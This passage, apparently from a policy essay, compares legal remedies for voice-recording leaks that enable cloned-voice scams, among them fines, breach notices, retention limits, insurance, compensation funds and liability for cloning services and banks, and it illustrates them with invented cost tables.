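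That ban reduces the benefit of keeping recordings, whereas a fine only adds to the cost. A maker that keeps old audio to train models has no reason to pay even a small storage bill if the law forbids the training. The FTC went further in a 2021 case, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete models trained on users' faces. A maker that could lose a model as well as the data has more to lose than a fine.

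Larger penalties are possible. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) lists Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas in 2024 under a state law that also covers voiceprints. The GDPR allows regulators to fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The usual difficulty with fines is that firms are unlikely to be caught. Suppose a maker with 10 million users expects a $25 million fine but thinks there is only a 1% chance of one each year. Its expected cost is 2.5 cents per user, which would not persuade it to delete recordings worth $1 per user. Regulators could raise the fine or inspect more firms. But very large fines might lead makers to drop useful features to avoid a dispute over an unclear rule, and a small toy company may close.

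### Telling people about a leak

Breach notification laws require a firm that loses people's data to tell those people, a regulator or both, even if nobody can show that a scam followed. The cost rises with the number of people to notify, and a firm doesn't have to write to people whose data it no longer held when the breach happened.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) is the source of the 6.1% estimate that CNIL used, which covers only identity theft caused by breaches. US states adopted disclosure laws at different times, so the researchers compared changes in identity theft reports to the FTC, from 2002 to 2009, between states that had just adopted a law and states that had not. They allowed for fixed differences between states and for national trends.

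According to the paper, corporate breaches cause up to 35% of known identity theft. At that share, the laws would have cut total identity theft by about 2% (0.061 × 0.35). The true effect could be larger, because a notice may prompt someone to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored, making the laws look less effective. It could also be smaller if the states that passed the laws first were improving consumer protection in other ways.

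The effect on voice scams is probably weaker, because the notice goes to Ruth, not her father. Many US state laws also cover only listed kinds of data, such as identity numbers and bank details, so a maker that loses ordinary recordings may not have to tell anyone. A regulator could add recordings to the list and require the notice to suggest that families agree on a code word. That would cost little, though people who get many notices may stop reading them.

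Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). These reports could provide the yearly leak rate that the cost formula lacks, but only if someone publishes the totals and counts exposed audio separately from other incidents.

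### Limits on how long firms keep recordings

A retention limit directly restricts the voice recordings a firm can keep. A regulator can enforce it without tracing a scam back to a leak, and can find a violation before the recordings are stolen, but choosing the limit is difficult.

Under the GDPR, firms may keep personal data in identifiable form no longer than its purpose requires. This lets a regulator treat a medical dictation service differently from a toy, but a device maker that defines its purpose as "improving our services" can argue for keeping data for a very long time. In the US, a 2025 change to the federal rules on children's online privacy expressly bans indefinite retention and requires a written retention policy but, like the GDPR, sets no number of days.

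A fixed limit on how long makers can keep recordings is easier to check, but also easier to get wrong. A 30-day limit would still leave enough of Ruth's speech on file for a good clone, and it would stop the maker from studying rare accents over several months. It would protect former customers more, because all their recordings would be gone within 30 days of their last use. A regulator could therefore set a short limit for inactive accounts and let makers keep audio from active users for longer if those users agree.

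It is hard to check from outside whether a firm complies with a retention limit. Yelovets argues in *When a voice becomes data* that voiceprint litigation gives firms a reason to document how they collect, share and delete voice data. Those records would also help an auditor enforce the limit, so lawsuits and retention rules can support each other.

### Firms that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that liability is a much weaker deterrent when a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. A toy company worth $20 million loses $20 million whether it causes $30 million of harm or $150 million, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the additional $120 million.

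Compulsory insurance could restore firms' incentive to keep fewer recordings, as it restores drivers' incentive to drive carefully. The insurer would have to pay claims in full, so it would want to charge more to firms that store many recordings, or require them to delete some. A start-up that stores no audio could get a cheap policy.

Insurance premiums may not closely reflect how many recordings a firm keeps. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) studied the cyber insurance documents that US insurers file with state regulators and found that many premiums were based on a firm's revenue or assets, then adjusted for its security and the kind of data it held. A maker that deletes most of its recordings might therefore save little if its revenue stays the same. Insurers also need data on past losses to set premiums, and no one has that data for stolen voices. Small firms would probably pay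 higher premiums because of that uncertainty. And insurance covers only what the law makes the firm pay for, so it would not help Ruth's father while he has no claim.

A public compensation fund modeled on the US fund for vaccine injuries could pay him. Vaccine manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, and people with certain listed injuries can get compensation without proving fault or, in many cases, causation. A voice fund could charge device makers a yearly levy for each person whose voice recordings they keep, and pay victims of distress scams a fixed share of their loss.

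It would be unfair to charge makers for scams that mostly used public videos, so the levy should cover only the leaks' estimated share of losses. If the levy were $0.30 per person, a maker would keep recordings worth $1 to it but delete a former customer's recordings worth $0.05. However, a flat levy would not reward good security, because a maker that left its database open would pay the same rate as one with secure servers. Fraudulent claims would also be a problem, because few victims have a recording of the call.

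A fund paid for by taxpayers would compensate victims just as well but give makers no reason to delete anything. Under the EU directive, countries may use compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue", when a liable firm is insolvent.

### Cloning services and banks

Some rules would instead target the cloning step of the scam. A cloning service can require its customers to read a random sentence aloud, then check that their voice matches the sample. Someone holding Ruth's stolen recordings could not easily pass that check. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six cloning products and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning someone without consent.

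The law on such services is developing mainly around performers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, allows lawsuits against suppliers of tools whose main purpose is to produce a person's voice without permission. In October 2026 a California judge refused to throw out a claim by David Greene, a former NPR host, over an AI voice in Google's NotebookLM (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). His claim concerns imitation rather than fraud, and it has yet to succeed.

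Holding cloning services liable would protect people wherever the recording came from, including public videos. Criminals could avoid these services by running free models at home, but liability might still stop less skilled fraudsters. If services also had to record which sample each customer used, it could help trace a cloned voice to its source. Keeping the samples themselves would create another store of voices to steal. A service could instead keep a hash, a short code computed from the file, which would show whether a sample exactly matched a leaked recording but could not be turned back into speech. With a simple hash, even a slight change to the file would prevent a match.

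Making banks refund victims will probably prevent more fraud than making device makers delete recordings, because banks can also stop scams that use a voice cloned from a public video, or no cloned voice at all. But a refund rule does nothing about scams paid in cash, or about strangers listening to a family's conversations.

The two approaches also affect each other. In the earlier example, criminals target 1% of the people whose recordings leaked, succeed 10% of the time and take $15,000 each time, so the average fraud loss is $15 per person. If banks stopped half the payments, the loss and the right charge for the maker would both fall to $7.50. Rules that make each party pay the whole loss would charge for the same harm twice.

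### The cheapest design under each rule

The next example compares how the rules affect two makers with 10 million users each. The careful maker has a 2% chance of a leak each year, and the careless one has a 20% chance. All the figures are invented, and the example counts only harm from fraud.

| Design | Value to the maker per user per year | Users with enough speech on file |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $1.00 | 100% |
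| Keep for 30 days | $0.80 | 60% |
| Keep only volunteers' recordings | $0.40 | 1% |
| Delete immediately | $0 | None |
| On-device recognition | −$1.50 | None |

At $15 per leaked speaker, the careful maker causes an expected loss of $0.30 per user (0.02 × $15) if it keeps every recording. Keeping everything is still its best design, because it leaves $0.70 per user after subtracting the harm, compared with $0.62 for keeping recordings for 30 days and just under $0.40 for keeping only volunteers' recordings. If the careless maker keeps everything, the expected loss is $3 per user (0.20 × $15). Its best design is to keep only volunteers' recordings, which leaves $0.37 ($0.40 − 0.20 × 1% × $15).

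A good rule would therefore change the careless maker's design and leave the careful maker's alone. A fixed payment of $15 for each speaker whose recordings leak does this. It matches the average harm, and it is due at the time of the leak, so nobody has to find a scam. But if the careless maker had only $20 million, it could pay at most $2 per user, and keeping everything would again be its cheapest choice. Requiring makers to buy insurance priced by risk would correct that.

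On these figures, a payment of $1,000 per leaked speaker is too high because it would stop the careful maker from keeping recordings that are worth more than the harm they cause. A 30-day limit is also flawed because it would cost the careful maker $0.20 per user to prevent $0.12 of fraud, and would still leave the careless maker causing $1.80 of harm.

None of the rules here makes on-device recognition the cheapest design, because deleting audio immediately also leaves no stored recordings and costs the maker $1.50 less. A regulator who wanted speech to stay in the home would have to require on-device recognition or wait for cheaper chips.

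The right payment depends on the share of people with leaked recordings whom criminals target, which is unknown. If that share were 0.01% instead of 1%, the payment should be $0.15, and even the careless maker could reasonably keep its recordings if fraud were the only concern. Any payment triggered by a leak also gives a maker a reason not to look for leaks, so the penalty for hiding a leak would have to be higher than the payment for admitting it.

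In the table, "proof" means proof that a leak caused a particular scam. For the negligence and strict liability rows, one loss in 100 can be proved.

| Rule | Proof needed? | Does the cost rise with the people on file? | Careful maker's cheapest design | Careless maker's cheapest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Slightly, if the maker was careless | Keep everything | Keep everything |
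| Strict liability | Yes | Slightly | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| $15 per leaked speaker | No | Yes | Keep everything | Volunteers only |
| $15 per leaked speaker, maker has $20 million | No | Only up to its assets | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| The same, with insurance priced by risk | No | Yes | Keep everything | Volunteers only |
| $1,000 per leaked speaker | No | Yes | Volunteers only | Delete immediately |
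| $1,000 per voiceprint taken without consent | No | Not once people consent | Keep everything, with consent forms | Keep everything, with consent forms |
| $25 million fine, 1% chance a year | No | No | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Breach notices costing $2 per person | No | Yes, but too little | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| 30-day limit, fully enforced | No | No | Keep for 30 days | Keep for 30 days |
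| Compensation fund, $0.30 levy per person on file | No | Yes, whatever the security | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Compensation fund paid for by taxpayers | No | No | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Liability for banks or cloning services only | No | No | Keep everything | Keep everything |
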